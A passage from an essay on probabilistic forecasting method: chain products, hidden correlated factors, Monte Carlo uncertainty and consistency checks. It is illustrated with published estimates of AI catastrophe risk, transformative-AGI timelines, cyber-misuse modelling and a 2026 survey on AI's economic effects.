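The difference arises because every success is evidence that the factor is present.

| Stage | Probability that the factor is present, given the earlier successes | Probability of this stage, given the earlier successes | Correct running product | Running product at 60% a stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
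| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89.3% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 89.8% | 26.6% | 4.7% |

Forecasters can know the rule and still make the error. Silver knew about conditional probability, but Arbital suggests that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one. A forecaster who moved only halfway from 60% to the correct figure at each stage would get a total of 12%, less than half the correct total.

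The adjustment is hard because the forecaster often doesn't know what the hidden factor is. If three stages they expected to fail have all succeeded, the most likely explanation is that they misunderstand something about the subject. They should then give more weight to the views of people who expected those successes, even if they can't see what those people understood. Few forecasters think to do this when the three successes are only hypothetical.

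A factor of this kind seems to have influenced the people who assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises. Lifland and Soares gave much higher probabilities than Carlsmith to premise 3 (safe systems are much harder to build) and premise 5 (humanity loses power). One general attitude, such as how strongly a person expects sudden jumps in what AI can do, may lie behind both answers. Someone who is unsure which attitude is right should therefore give premise 5 a higher probability if they suppose premise 3 is true. The superforecasters didn't fit this pattern, since they gave premise 3 a higher probability than Carlsmith did and premise 5 a much lower one.

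Success at one stage can also make success at a later stage less likely. If a trillion-dollar accident would frighten governments into shutting AI systems down, premise 4 makes premise 5 less likely, and a forecaster who ignores the connection will get a total that is too high. Ignoring connections between stages makes a long product too low only if successes tend to occur together.

### Shading towards the middle

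Many people are reluctant to give a probability as high as 95%. If six stages each have a true probability of 95%, the product is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each stage 85% gets 38%. Each estimate looks reasonable by itself, but the errors don't cancel because they all go in the same direction.

Partition dependence, which pulls estimates towards equal shares, would have the same effect. A stage either succeeds or fails, so the equal share is 50%. The illustrative model used earlier for lists of scenarios turns a considered estimate of 95% into 81.5%, and six stages at 81.5% multiply to 29%.

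Yudkowsky thinks the danger is greatest for people who have read the research on overconfidence. They have learned that things people call 90% certain often happen less than 90% of the time, so they distrust their own high probabilities and lower them. This is a good habit for a single forecast, but doing it at each of six stages and multiplying the results amounts to a very confident claim that the final outcome won't happen.

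A skeptic can exploit this reluctance by adding stages. A forecaster who splits a stage in two has to give each half a higher probability than the original stage to keep the product the same. Someone who defaults to about 80% for every stage gets 33% from five stages and 11% from ten.

When a stage really is improbable, shading its probability toward the middle makes the total too high. Two stages at 5% each give 0.25%, but estimating both at 15% gives 2.25%, nine times as much. If David Thorstad had rounded his two smallest probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, 0.1% and 0.5%, up to 5%, his total would have been 500 times higher. The multiple-stage fallacy is therefore a reason to suspect moderate probabilities, but not in itself a reason to prefer a higher total.

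### Stages that the outcome doesn't need

Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the convention, which never took place because Trump arrived with enough delegates to win outright. A chain that requires winning a contested convention leaves out the futures in which the convention isn't contested.

Suppose a forecast has three stages at 80%, 50% and 50%, for a product of 20%. If the outcome still has a 25% chance when the first stage succeeds and the second fails, that route adds 80% × 50% × 25% = 10%, and the total is 30%. The 20% is the probability that all three stages succeed, so it is only a lower bound on the probability of the outcome, which is what Carlsmith called his own product.

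Conditioning more carefully doesn't fix this error, because the outcome can have other routes even when every conditional probability in the chain is right. The forecaster can add the missing routes, as in the calculation above, or reword the stage so that the outcome requires it, for example as "Trump wins the convention or doesn't have to fight one."

### What remains of the objection

By the chain rule, if every stage is necessary and each probability is correct given all the earlier stages, the product is correct, however many stages there are and however small it is. A critic therefore has to point to a stage that isn't needed or a conditional probability that is too low, because a large number of stages doesn't by itself show that the forecast is wrong.

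Yudkowsky goes further and calls multiplying stages "a doomed methodology". He says he has never used it, and argues that if Silver couldn't do it properly, other people shouldn't try. This seems too strong, because the alternative is a direct estimate, which can hide how many things have to happen, as Carlsmith warned. The professional forecasters who committed the conjunction fallacy in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment would have benefited from multiplying.

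Underestimating one stage doesn't make the total too low if another stage is too high. One argument against long chains is itself a long chain that fails for this reason. It starts with a 90% chance that a good forecaster doesn't underestimate the first stage, followed by 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the later stages as the conditions pile up. The product is 8%, which is supposed to mean a 92% chance that the forecaster has underestimated the total. The argument treats all six successes as necessary when they aren't, which is the same mistake Silver made with the contested convention.

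### Adding up routes

People who want an outcome to look likely can make the opposite error by listing many routes to it, giving each a modest probability and adding them up.

Suppose there are four routes to some disaster, each with a probability of 10%. The probability that at least one happens depends on how the routes are related:

| Relation between the four routes | Probability of at least one |
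|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 40% |
| They are independent | 34.4% |
| They always happen together | 10% |

The sum is correct only in the first row. In every other row it is too high, and with twelve such routes it would be 120%. Hidden factors also affect the total. If all four routes are likely in a world where AI systems are hard to control, and unlikely in any other, the disasters will tend to occur in the same futures, and the chance of at least one will be nearer to 10% than to 40%.

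A safe method is to take the routes in order and add the probability that each one happens when none of the earlier ones has. For four independent routes at 10% each, this gives 10% + (90% × 10%) + (81% × 10%) + (72.9% × 10%) = 34.4%. If the routes share a cause, the first route's failure to happen is evidence that the cause is absent, so the forecaster should lower the second route's 10% before multiplying it by 90%.

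Shading also distorts the total when an outcome can happen by several routes. If four independent routes each have a 2% chance, the total is about 8%, but a forecaster who dislikes saying 2% and gives each route 10% gets about 34%. Critics of chains rarely write out this kind of calculation. More often they call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the reader to imagine a large total, which is harder to check than a product of six numbers.

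### Ten factors and a total of 0.4%

The most discussed long chain about AI since Carlsmith's is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), in which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten factors. They used Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AGI, AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. This definition is demanding because it includes physical work.

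| Factor | Probability given the earlier factors | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AI can learn tasks faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running the AI costs less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
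| 6. Regulation doesn't cause a fatal delay | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. Problems caused by AI don't | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. Wars don't | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

Critics immediately brought up the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had multiplied conditional probabilities throughout, and had raised several of them because progress on AGI would speed up the other stages. They also denied that transformative AGI could arrive without passing through their stages. Their 70% for wars, for example, is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043. That includes futures with wars that cause no such delay, and they expected most wars to cause none.

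They also argued that a total above 10% would require probabilities that feel unreasonably high. To reach 10%, the ten factors need an average (geometric mean) of 79%, compared with 58% in their table. An average of 70% gives about 3%. Whether 79% is unreasonable depends on how closely the factors are connected. It would be optimistic for ten unrelated obstacles but might be too low for ten that are mostly overcome together, as in the table with the hidden factor, where the correct figure passes 79% at the third stage.

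One critic objected to the structure with an analogy. Suppose there are five independent quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. Their *sum* has a 50% chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are above average is only 1/32, or about 3%. Conditioning can't close the gap, because the five are independent and 1/32 is already the correct probability that all of them are above average. The mistake is to use it as the probability for the sum. In the same way, better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and a cleverer AI can get by with clumsier robots, but the paper treats each as a separate requirement.

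The authors replied that their view was not that simple, and the critic withdrew part of the charge because the paper's cost estimate does allow for algorithms far more efficient than the brain. But the critic still asked what the 60% and the 40% meant. If the third stage already covers how well the algorithms use computing power, it is hard to say what has to be true for the first stage to succeed. Each necessary stage needs a definition that someone could check, and the lack of one was probably the paper's main weakness.

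Another critic, reviewing the later factors, pointed out that much of the 30% risk from war came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But under factor 5, chip production has already grown enormously, probably in many countries, so Taiwan matters less. One author accepted this and said they had perhaps stayed too close to today's distribution of chip factories. This is a clear case of weak conditioning, even though the authors were trying hard to avoid it. It has little effect on the forecast, because the total would rise only to 1.1% even if all five threats in the lower half of the table disappeared.

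The same critic's other point could change the total far more. The paper counts events that could knock the world off the path to transformative AGI but none that could push it onto the path. An international race could do that, or a boom in investment. So could an expensive early AGI that turns out to be good at science. Suppose each of these three has a 5% chance of bringing success by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the date. At least one then succeeds with a probability of 14.3%, and the total is

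(98.9% × 14.3%) + (1.1% × 37.7%) = 14.5%,

where 37.7% is the product of the last five factors. That is 36 times the paper's figure. An author replied that they hadn't explicitly given these cases any probability, and that it was very reasonable to do so.

The critic admitted that 5% is generous, since a world that the first five factors rule out may be decades away from success, and one lucky event might not be enough. But even at 1% each, the total is 3.3%, eight times the original. When the product is this small, the total depends almost entirely on how likely the outcome is in futures outside the chain.

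The first critic and one of the authors agreed that their main disagreement was over how much AI would speed up its own development, which is a hidden factor in the sense used above. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 30% chance of taking over most AI research by the mid-2030s, and that the first five factors would then have a joint probability of one third. This branch alone would put the joint probability of those factors at 10% or more, compared with the paper's running product of 1.1%, and the final total at 3.8% or more. If the chain had first split on whether AI takes over most AI research, the disagreement would have been explicit.

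### The factors since 2023

Later events are relevant to some of the factors but settle none. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that AI learns quickly where a computer can simulate the task and mark the result, as in the game of Go, and slowly where it has to practice in the real world, as in driving. R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, fits their distinction because it learned to reason partly by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, which a computer can mark. Driverless taxis from Waymo now carry paying passengers in several American cities, which shows that the slow kind of learning can also succeed. But Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and an AI that needed that long for each occupation would miss the 2043 deadline.

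Factor 7, delay caused by AI itself, was easy to overlook in 2023. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 are delays of this kind. A pause of a few weeks takes up very little of the seventeen years that remain, so the 90% estimate still looks defensible. But a company that can't control its most capable systems might have to stop for much longer.

The overall probabilities calculated earlier from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel suggest roughly 27% for AGI by 2043, compared with the paper's 0.4%. The panel's definition is easier to meet, since it leaves out jobs that are mainly physical and allows higher running costs. Removing the robot factor from the paper's chain raises its total to 0.7%, and also treating the cost factor as certain raises it to 4.2%. The panel's figure is still more than six times higher, so either the panel is too optimistic about the remaining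 factors or the chain is too pessimistic about them.

### A chain that ends in survival

People who expect an AI catastrophe have faced the same accusation. Some of them argue that humanity has to get AI right on the "first critical try". Developers can test and correct weak systems, but a system stronger than its makers may be impossible to correct, so the safety methods have to work the first time they matter. Suppose two dozen things change between the weak systems and the strong one, and the methods have to cope with every change. If they have a 95% chance of coping with each change, the chance that they cope with all of them is 29%. An overall chance of 90% would require 99.6% for each.

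Critics answer that the two dozen changes aren't separate tests. Image generators learned to get hands, birds, color and composition right together. Someone who treated these as separate tests could have argued that no program would ever draw pictures people enjoy. On this view, a safety method that handles the first ten changes is probably general enough to handle most of the rest.

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that image generators didn't succeed on the first try. Early ones produced grotesque pictures that harmed nobody, and developers improved them over several years. Developers couldn't make AI safe in the same way if a single failure were fatal.

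This exchange also shows that a forecaster needs to know how the earlier stages went. Suppose a team fixes each of three problems, but notices each one only after it has done minor damage. The team has passed three stages, but its record suggests that it will also notice the fourth problem too late. If it had foreseen and prevented all three, its record would be a reason for more confidence about the fourth. The chain rule uses the probability of passing the fourth stage given only that the team solved three problems, which is an average over both kinds of team.

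This argument also has an optional stage, because it assumes that AI systems will at some point become impossible to correct. If monitoring and other defenses improve along with the systems, the level of ability at which a system becomes uncontrollable keeps rising, and the critical try may come much later or never. Few people would bet on defenses keeping up indefinitely, but the 29% leaves out this route to survival.

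### Tests for a chain

The quickest test for these errors is to build a second chain that leads to the opposite outcome. Trump could have lost the 2016 Republican nomination if most Republican voters opposed him, his rivals dropped out in time, and their supporters united behind one candidate. Invented probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60% give him a 25% chance of losing in this way, while Silver's chain gave him a 1.6% chance of winning. Together, the two chains cover only 27% of the possible futures. The forecaster has to decide who wins in the other 73%, and that decision matters more than anything in either chain. If the two chains add up to nearly 100%, the choice of direction has probably done little harm.

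Merging stages tests whether their definitions make sense. An AI that does an hour of human work for $25 must already have the algorithms, so the first three factors in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table nearly describe a single event. A reader who accepts each factor separately, but thinks such an AI has a 30% chance of existing by 2043, would have to revise either the factors, whose product is 3.8%, or the 30% estimate.

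Splitting a stage tests whether a forecaster is shading the probabilities. A stage at 60% can become three smaller ones, which must average about 84% to multiply back to 60%. If the forecaster gives each of the three about 60%, the product drops to about 22%, and the forecaster was choosing numbers out of habit. The test works best if the forecaster waits a few days before judging the smaller stages, or if a second person judges them without knowing the original figure.

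To test the conditioning, the forecaster can estimate the last stage first. They write a short news report, dated just before that stage, in which every earlier stage has happened, and include whatever else would probably be true by then. In a report for Silver's chain, Trump would have won most of the primaries, nearly all his rivals would have quit, and party officials would be starting to accept him. The forecaster gives a probability for the convention only after writing this report. If the result is 90% and the original chain had 50%, the other late stages probably need to be re-estimated in the same way. The forecaster can also write two reports, one in which the earlier stages happened easily and one in which they barely happened, because the probability of the last stage may be very different in each.

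The final test is to compare the product with a direct estimate made before any multiplication. For Carlsmith's premises, the superforecasters' median direct estimate was five times the product of their medians. Closing a gap of that size across six stages means raising each stage's probability by about 31% of its value, for example from 50% to 65%. The direct estimate isn't more trustworthy just because it came first, and the forecaster may have overlooked a necessary step. If they can name a route to the outcome that the chain omits, or a stage that deserves a higher probability, they should correct the chain. If they search thoroughly and find neither, they have some reason to lower the direct estimate.

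## Carrying uncertainty about each probability through to the total

A forecaster may be fairly sure of one probability in a chain and have almost no idea about another, yet the calculation treats both as single numbers. One remedy is to replace each number with a spread of possible values and see how much the total varies. People have drawn very different conclusions from this method, mostly because a spread of totals can be averaged in more than one way.

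### What it means to be unsure of a probability

Someone whose probability is a degree of belief can still be unsure what they would believe if they knew more. A distribution over the probability shows how far new information could move it. For example, suppose one coin is fair and another is drawn at random from a box in which half the coins land heads 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. A ticket that pays 100 dollars if the next flip lands heads is worth 50 dollars with either coin. After one flip lands heads, the same ticket on the following flip is still worth 50 dollars with the fair coin, but 82 dollars with the coin from the box.

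Uncertainty about a value is different from variation from year to year. An expert might know exactly how many ransomware attacks happen in an average year without knowing how many will happen next year. When Murray and colleagues ask experts for an interval around each estimate, they want it to cover only the expert's ignorance of the true value, not that variation.

### Two uncertain stages

*Monte Carlo simulation* carries these distributions through to the total. The computer draws a random value for each part, combines the values in the usual way, records the total and starts again. After several thousand rounds, the totals show how widely the answer could vary.

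The smallest useful case is a chain of two stages, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the two uncertainties are independent, four combinations are equally likely:

| Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean of the four products is 25%, which is also what the forecaster would get by multiplying 50% by 50% and ignoring the uncertainty. The median, the middle value when the products are in order, is only 9%. (A computer would find these figures approximately. With 100 draws, its mean would typically be off by about three percentage points, and with 10,000 draws by a third of a point.)

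Suppose the probabilities of the two stages move together, so that both are 10% or both are 90%. The product is then 1% or 81%, and the mean is 41%. If they move in opposite directions, the product is always 9%.

A short derivation covers all three cases. Let X and Y be the uncertain probabilities, with means a and b. Write X = a + u and Y = b + v, where u and v are the deviations from the means. Then

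XY = ab + av + bu + uv.

The deviations average zero, so the two middle terms vanish when we take the mean. What remains is

mean of XY = ab + mean of uv.

The last term is the *covariance* of X and Y. It is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. In the example, each deviation is 40 percentage points up or down, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points, when the stages move together, zero when they are independent, and minus 16 points when they move in opposite directions. Adding the covariance to 25% gives the three means.

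The chain rule gives the same 41% when the stages move together, because success at the first raises the probability of the second from 50% to 82%, and 50% × 82% = 41%. A forecaster who estimated the second stage's probability assuming the first had succeeded has already included the covariance and shouldn't add it again. If the distributions weren't estimated on that assumption, the simulation has to draw linked values. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas, functions that specify how uncertain quantities move together, as a tool for this.

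### An estimate of 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable funder, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. It put the probability of a catastrophe from AGI, if people develop it, at 15%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry by a health economist posting as Froolow, arrived at 1.6%.

Froolow surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow adapted the questions from Carlsmith's six premises, but assumed that AGI had been invented, dropped the 2070 deadline and excluded catastrophes caused by people deliberately giving an AI a catastrophic task. The average answers ranged from 57% (the AI's power grows until nearly all of humanity is disempowered) to 97% (there are strong incentives to build and use it). These averages multiply to 18.7%, while the respondents' direct estimates of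 the overall probability averaged 23.2%.

Froolow then ran a simulation with 5,000 rounds. In each round, the computer picked one respondent's answer to the first question, probably a different respondent's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers. About half the totals were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more.

Low answers have this effect because a single premise at 10% keeps the total at or below 10%, however high the other five are. Froolow concluded that "means are misleading" for a chain like this, and that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

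The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by converting each of the 5,000 totals to odds, multiplying them together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability. The simple mean of the same totals was 9.65%.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the 18.7%. Froolow had also used the geometric mean of the odds to average the answers to each premise, and this kind of average is pulled towards the answers closest to 0% or 100%. It gives 99.0% for answers of 90% and 99.9%, whose simple mean is 95.0%, and 1.0% for totals of 0.1% and 10%, whose simple mean is 5.1%. So it tends to raise the averages for premises that most people find likely, and to lower the average of totals that are mostly small. With independent draws, the simple mean of the totals should equal the product of the simple means of the premises, apart from sampling error. Most of the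 fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from changing the kind of average, and the simulation doesn't show that uncertainty reduces the risk.

### The probability for a single decision

Critics objected that a probability of a probability reduces to a single number. If the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%, the average of the two. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 11%, but anyone who sold tickets for $11 that paid $100 if the catastrophe happened would lose an average of $7 per ticket.

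The simulation's results also rule out 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. The total was above 35% in 7.6% of the rounds, so the overall probability must be at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7%, even if the risk in all the other rounds were zero.

Froolow replied that the distribution mattered and the choice of average was a side issue. He compared the situation to buying a house in a neighborhood where some houses have faulty wiring. An owner who knows only that the risk of fire is 10% a year might buy expensive insurance. If a builder then mentions that houses wired by a man named Smith have a 50% risk each year and the rest have 1%, the owner's best plan is to find out who did the wiring, because an owner with a safe house needs to do very little, and one with a dangerous house should rewire it or sell.

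This is a good reason to look at the distribution, but the probability of a fire this year is still 10%. An insurer who can't find out who wired the house should base the premium on 10%. The owner can use the spread to estimate how much an inspection might be worth.

The spread also matters when the same risk recurs. For the average risk to be 10%, the chance that Smith did the wiring must be about 18%. The probability of at least one fire in five years is then 22%. Someone who applied 10% to each year independently would get 41%, because they would overlook that a year without a fire is evidence of good wiring.

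Another critic asked what the AI distribution was a distribution *over*. The survey respondents disagreed about how much harder it is to build a safe AGI than an unsafe one. The answer may be a fixed technical fact that people can only discover, or it may depend on whether careless developers can build AGI at all, which governments could influence. The survey answers look the same in both cases, even though the first favors research and the second favors policy.

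### Mixing one person's answers with another's

The simulation also assumed that answers to different premises were unrelated. A commenter illustrated how much this can matter with two imaginary people, one who gives 10% to each of the six premises and one who gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%. If one of them is right about all six premises, and each is equally likely to be the one, the probability of catastrophe is 47%. If the simulation instead picks one of the two at random for each premise, the mean total is only 2.6%, and almost every total comes from a combination of answers that neither person gave.

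Froolow checked this by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and averaging the results. The simple mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, so by the covariance rule, respondents' answers must have tended to be high or low together. Froolow regarded an error of this size as tolerable when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. But assuming independence lowered the estimated risk by almost half, which matters to someone who wants a probability to act on.

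The 1.6% also depended heavily on a few extreme answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each premise, the figure rose to about 7%.

The figures from the survey answer different questions:

| Figure | What it answers |
|---|---|
| 23.2% | What do respondents typically say when asked for the total directly? |
| 18.7% | What total follows from the typical answer to each premise? |
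| 17.3% | What is the probability of catastrophe, if each respondent is equally likely to be right about all six premises? |
| 9.65% | What is the probability, if being right about one premise has no bearing on being right about another? |
| 1.6% | What is a typical total, on the scale of odds, among randomly mixed answers? |
| About 50% | How often do randomly mixed answers give a total below 3%? |

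The 17.3% figure is the right one for someone who trusts these 42 people equally and has to make one decision now. It would be hard to defend as the view of experts in general, because the respondents were volunteers from websites whose readers already took AI risk seriously.

### The Analytica model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain in Analytica, a program that displays a model as a diagram of linked variables. Users can enter their own six probabilities or select those of Carlsmith or his reviewers. They can also turn each probability into a distribution as wide as the reviewers' disagreement. The model converts the reviewers' answers to log odds and fits a bell curve to them, which keeps every probability it draws between 0% and 100%.

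The modelers started with Carlsmith's 5% and gradually widened the distributions for all six premises. The median total fell to about 0.75%, but the mean fell only very slightly. The mean fell because they held each premise's median fixed. If the median is 95%, a wider distribution has much more room to spread downwards than upwards, so its mean falls.

They also explain why Froolow's method works for the Fermi paradox, the problem Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord applied it to in 2018. The paradox is that we see no alien civilizations when there should apparently be many. Suppose a fair coin toss determined whether there were ten billion alien civilizations or none. The average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance that we are alone. The paradox concerns the probability that the *number* of civilizations is below one, and a wider spread can raise that probability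 a lot without changing the average. In Carlsmith's chain, the uncertain quantity is already a probability, and the chance of catastrophe is its mean.

If the median is used instead of the mean, uncertainty about each stage can lower or raise the estimated risk, depending on whether the chain leads to catastrophe or to survival. Suppose catastrophe requires two stages, each with a probability of 50%, so the risk is 25%. If each stage's probability is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, as in the smallest case, the median risk falls to 9%. Now suppose that *survival* requires two such stages, so the risk of catastrophe is 75%. The same uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival to 9% and raises the median risk to 91%. The mean risk stays at 25% in the first chain and 75% in the second.

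The model draws the six probabilities independently, though the modelers think they are probably related. If people who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about the others, the covariances are positive, and widening the distributions would raise the mean of the total.

### Simulating the damage from cyberattacks

A more recent Monte Carlo simulation keeps each expert's answers together. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. As an invented example, if 100 attackers each made 50 attempts a year, and each attempt had a 2% chance of succeeding and causing $200,000 of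 damage, the expected damage would be $20 million a year.

The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. For one of the nine models, they then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the factors would change if attackers had AI systems able to solve particular test problems. The experts gave a best guess and an interval, discussed their disagreements and answered again. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. They ran a separate simulation for each expert and pooled the results, so an expert who expected both more attackers and more damage contributed some very high totals.

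In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage. The human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. As a result, a few draws with enormous damage can account for most of the mean, but they hardly affect the median.

The language models gave narrower intervals than the human experts, especially for more capable AI. Simulations based on those intervals would therefore produce a narrower spread of totals, but this does not show that the models' estimates were better informed. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

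### Finding the part that matters most

A *sensitivity analysis* shows which uncertain part has the greatest effect on the total. The simplest kind varies one part at a time from a low value to a high one and keeps the others fixed. The table shows the results for the invented forecast of explosive economic growth, whose total was 9.5%. The ranges are also invented.

| Part | Original value | Range | Range of the total |
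|---|---|---|---|
| Growth if many firms have the system | 30% | 10% to 60% | 5.5% to 15.5% |
| The breakthrough happens | 40% | 20% to 60% | 5.3% to 13.8% |
| Growth if one or two firms hold it | 20% | 10% to 40% | 8.3% to 11.9% |
| Growth without the breakthrough | 1% | 0.2% to 6% | 9.0% to 12.5% |
| Growth if governments restrict it | 5% | 1% to 20% | 9.3% to 10.4% |

The forecaster's estimate of growth under government restriction spans a twentyfold range, but that scenario has only a 6% probability, so the uncertainty moves the total by barely a point. More thought about that scenario would help little, and the time would be better spent on how growth would respond if many firms had the system.

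In a chain, doubling the probability of any one stage doubles the total, so the stage with the largest ratio between its high and low values can change the total the most. Moving a stage from 5% to 50% multiplies the total by ten, while moving one from 50% to 100% only doubles it.

Varying one probability at a time can hide the effect of a shared cause. If progress in AI requires few resources, both the breakthrough and the rapid growth after it become more likely. Varying the probabilities in the first two rows of the table together gives totals from 3.3% to 22.8%, a much wider range than varying either one alone.

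Another method is to sort the simulated totals and compare the probabilities behind the high and low ones. Froolow compared rounds with a total below 3% to rounds above 35%. Among the premises about an out-of-control AI, whether a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity best separated the two groups. The self-described experts also differed most from the whole group on this premise, at 76% against 57%. In the essay's conclusion, however, Froolow says the best question for telling high-risk and low-risk worlds apart is how difficult it is to make AI safe. Answers to both questions varied widely, and 42 respondents are probably too few to rank the questions reliably.

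### When a range says more than a point

The mean is enough for a single bet that someone must accept or refuse today. A range is more useful if they could wait and learn something first, as the homeowner could, or if the decision depends on a limit, such as a rule that annual damage must have less than a 1% chance of exceeding a billion dollars.

A forecaster who doesn't know how the parts are related can honestly give only a range for the total. A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small fragment of one, about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, which they doubted anyone could achieve.

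They got this answer both by multiplying the seven probabilities and by adding the seven doubts of 0.7%. Multiplying assumes the doubts are independent, and adding gives the worst case, in which no two components fail together. If all seven could only fail together, confidence in the fragment would be 99.3%. A developer who doesn't know how the doubts overlap can say only that it is between 95.1% and 99.3%.

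Where data are very scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of precise probabilities. Multiplying these bands along a chain quickly widens the range. If each of three stages has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

A simulation can narrow this range, but only with further assumptions. Suppose each stage's probability is spread evenly across its band on a log scale, so that it is as likely to be between 1% and 2% as between 5% and 10%, and the three uncertainties are independent. Then 90% of the products fall between about 1 in 210,000 and 1 in 4,700, a 46-fold range instead of a thousandfold one. If the three uncertainties are perfectly correlated, the 90% range is about 500-fold. Most of the apparent precision in the first result therefore comes from assuming independence, and a forecaster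 who can't defend that assumption should give the wider range.

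## Checking the parts against the whole: the 2026 survey on AI and the economy

Comparing the total with a direct estimate made beforehand can expose mistakes in a split as well as in a chain. The two numbers can be far apart, as they were when superforecasters judged Carlsmith's six premises.

In the invented forecast of explosive growth, the probability of that growth ranged from 1% without the breakthrough to 30% if many firms had the system. If the same forecaster directly estimated 35%, at least one of these numbers would have to be wrong, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. Changing the probabilities of the scenarios wouldn't help, since even someone certain that many firms would have the system would get only 30%. A direct estimate of 15% is compatible with the conditional probabilities, but not when they are combined with the forecaster's scenario probabilities,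 which makes the average 9.5%.

Both checks also work for quantities such as a growth rate. The overall mean is the weighted average of the means in the separate scenarios. Many surveys ask for medians instead, and the weighted average of medians only approximates the overall median. The range check still holds for medians. If the median growth rate is 4% or less in every scenario, growth has at least a 50% chance of being 4% or less in each one, and therefore overall, so an overall median of 5% would be a mistake.

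### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected both kinds of forecast from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. About half of the AI experts worked in the industry and half on AI policy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and only a small minority finished. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent.

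Every respondent gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone has put those abilities to use.

| Scenario | Programming | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | They unload dishwashers in some modern homes, more slowly than most people | 38.6% |
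| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | They do it in any American home, as fast as most people | 47.4% |
| Rapid | No human freelancer can outperform AI | They do it in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing too | 14.0% |

The full descriptions also cover research, novels, music, travel bookings and self-driving cars. The real future will probably match one scenario in some of these areas and another in the rest, so the researchers asked people to imagine a panel of experts meeting at the end of 2030 to choose the scenario that fits best. The probability of a scenario is the probability that more panelists choose it than either of the others. Every possible world has a closest match, so the partition needs no residual category.

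But people also had to predict how the panel would vote, which is easy to confuse with predicting AI. Survey respondents read that an earlier group of experts expected about 30% of panelists to choose the slow scenario, 48% the moderate and 22% the rapid. These figures are vote shares, so someone certain of that exact split should give the moderate scenario a probability of 100%, and anyone who copied the figures as probabilities answered the wrong question.

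### The economists' forecast for 2050

Respondents then forecast the growth of the American economy, once overall and once for each scenario. The figures are annual growth rates, adjusted for inflation and averaged over five years. For 2045 to 2049, the median economist forecast 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.8% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

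(38.6% × 2.0%) + (47.4% × 2.8%) + (14.0% × 3.5%) = 0.77% + 1.33% + 0.49% = 2.6%.

The median economist's overall forecast was 2.5%. The same calculation for every group, with its own average probabilities, gives:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total implied by the parts | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
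| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
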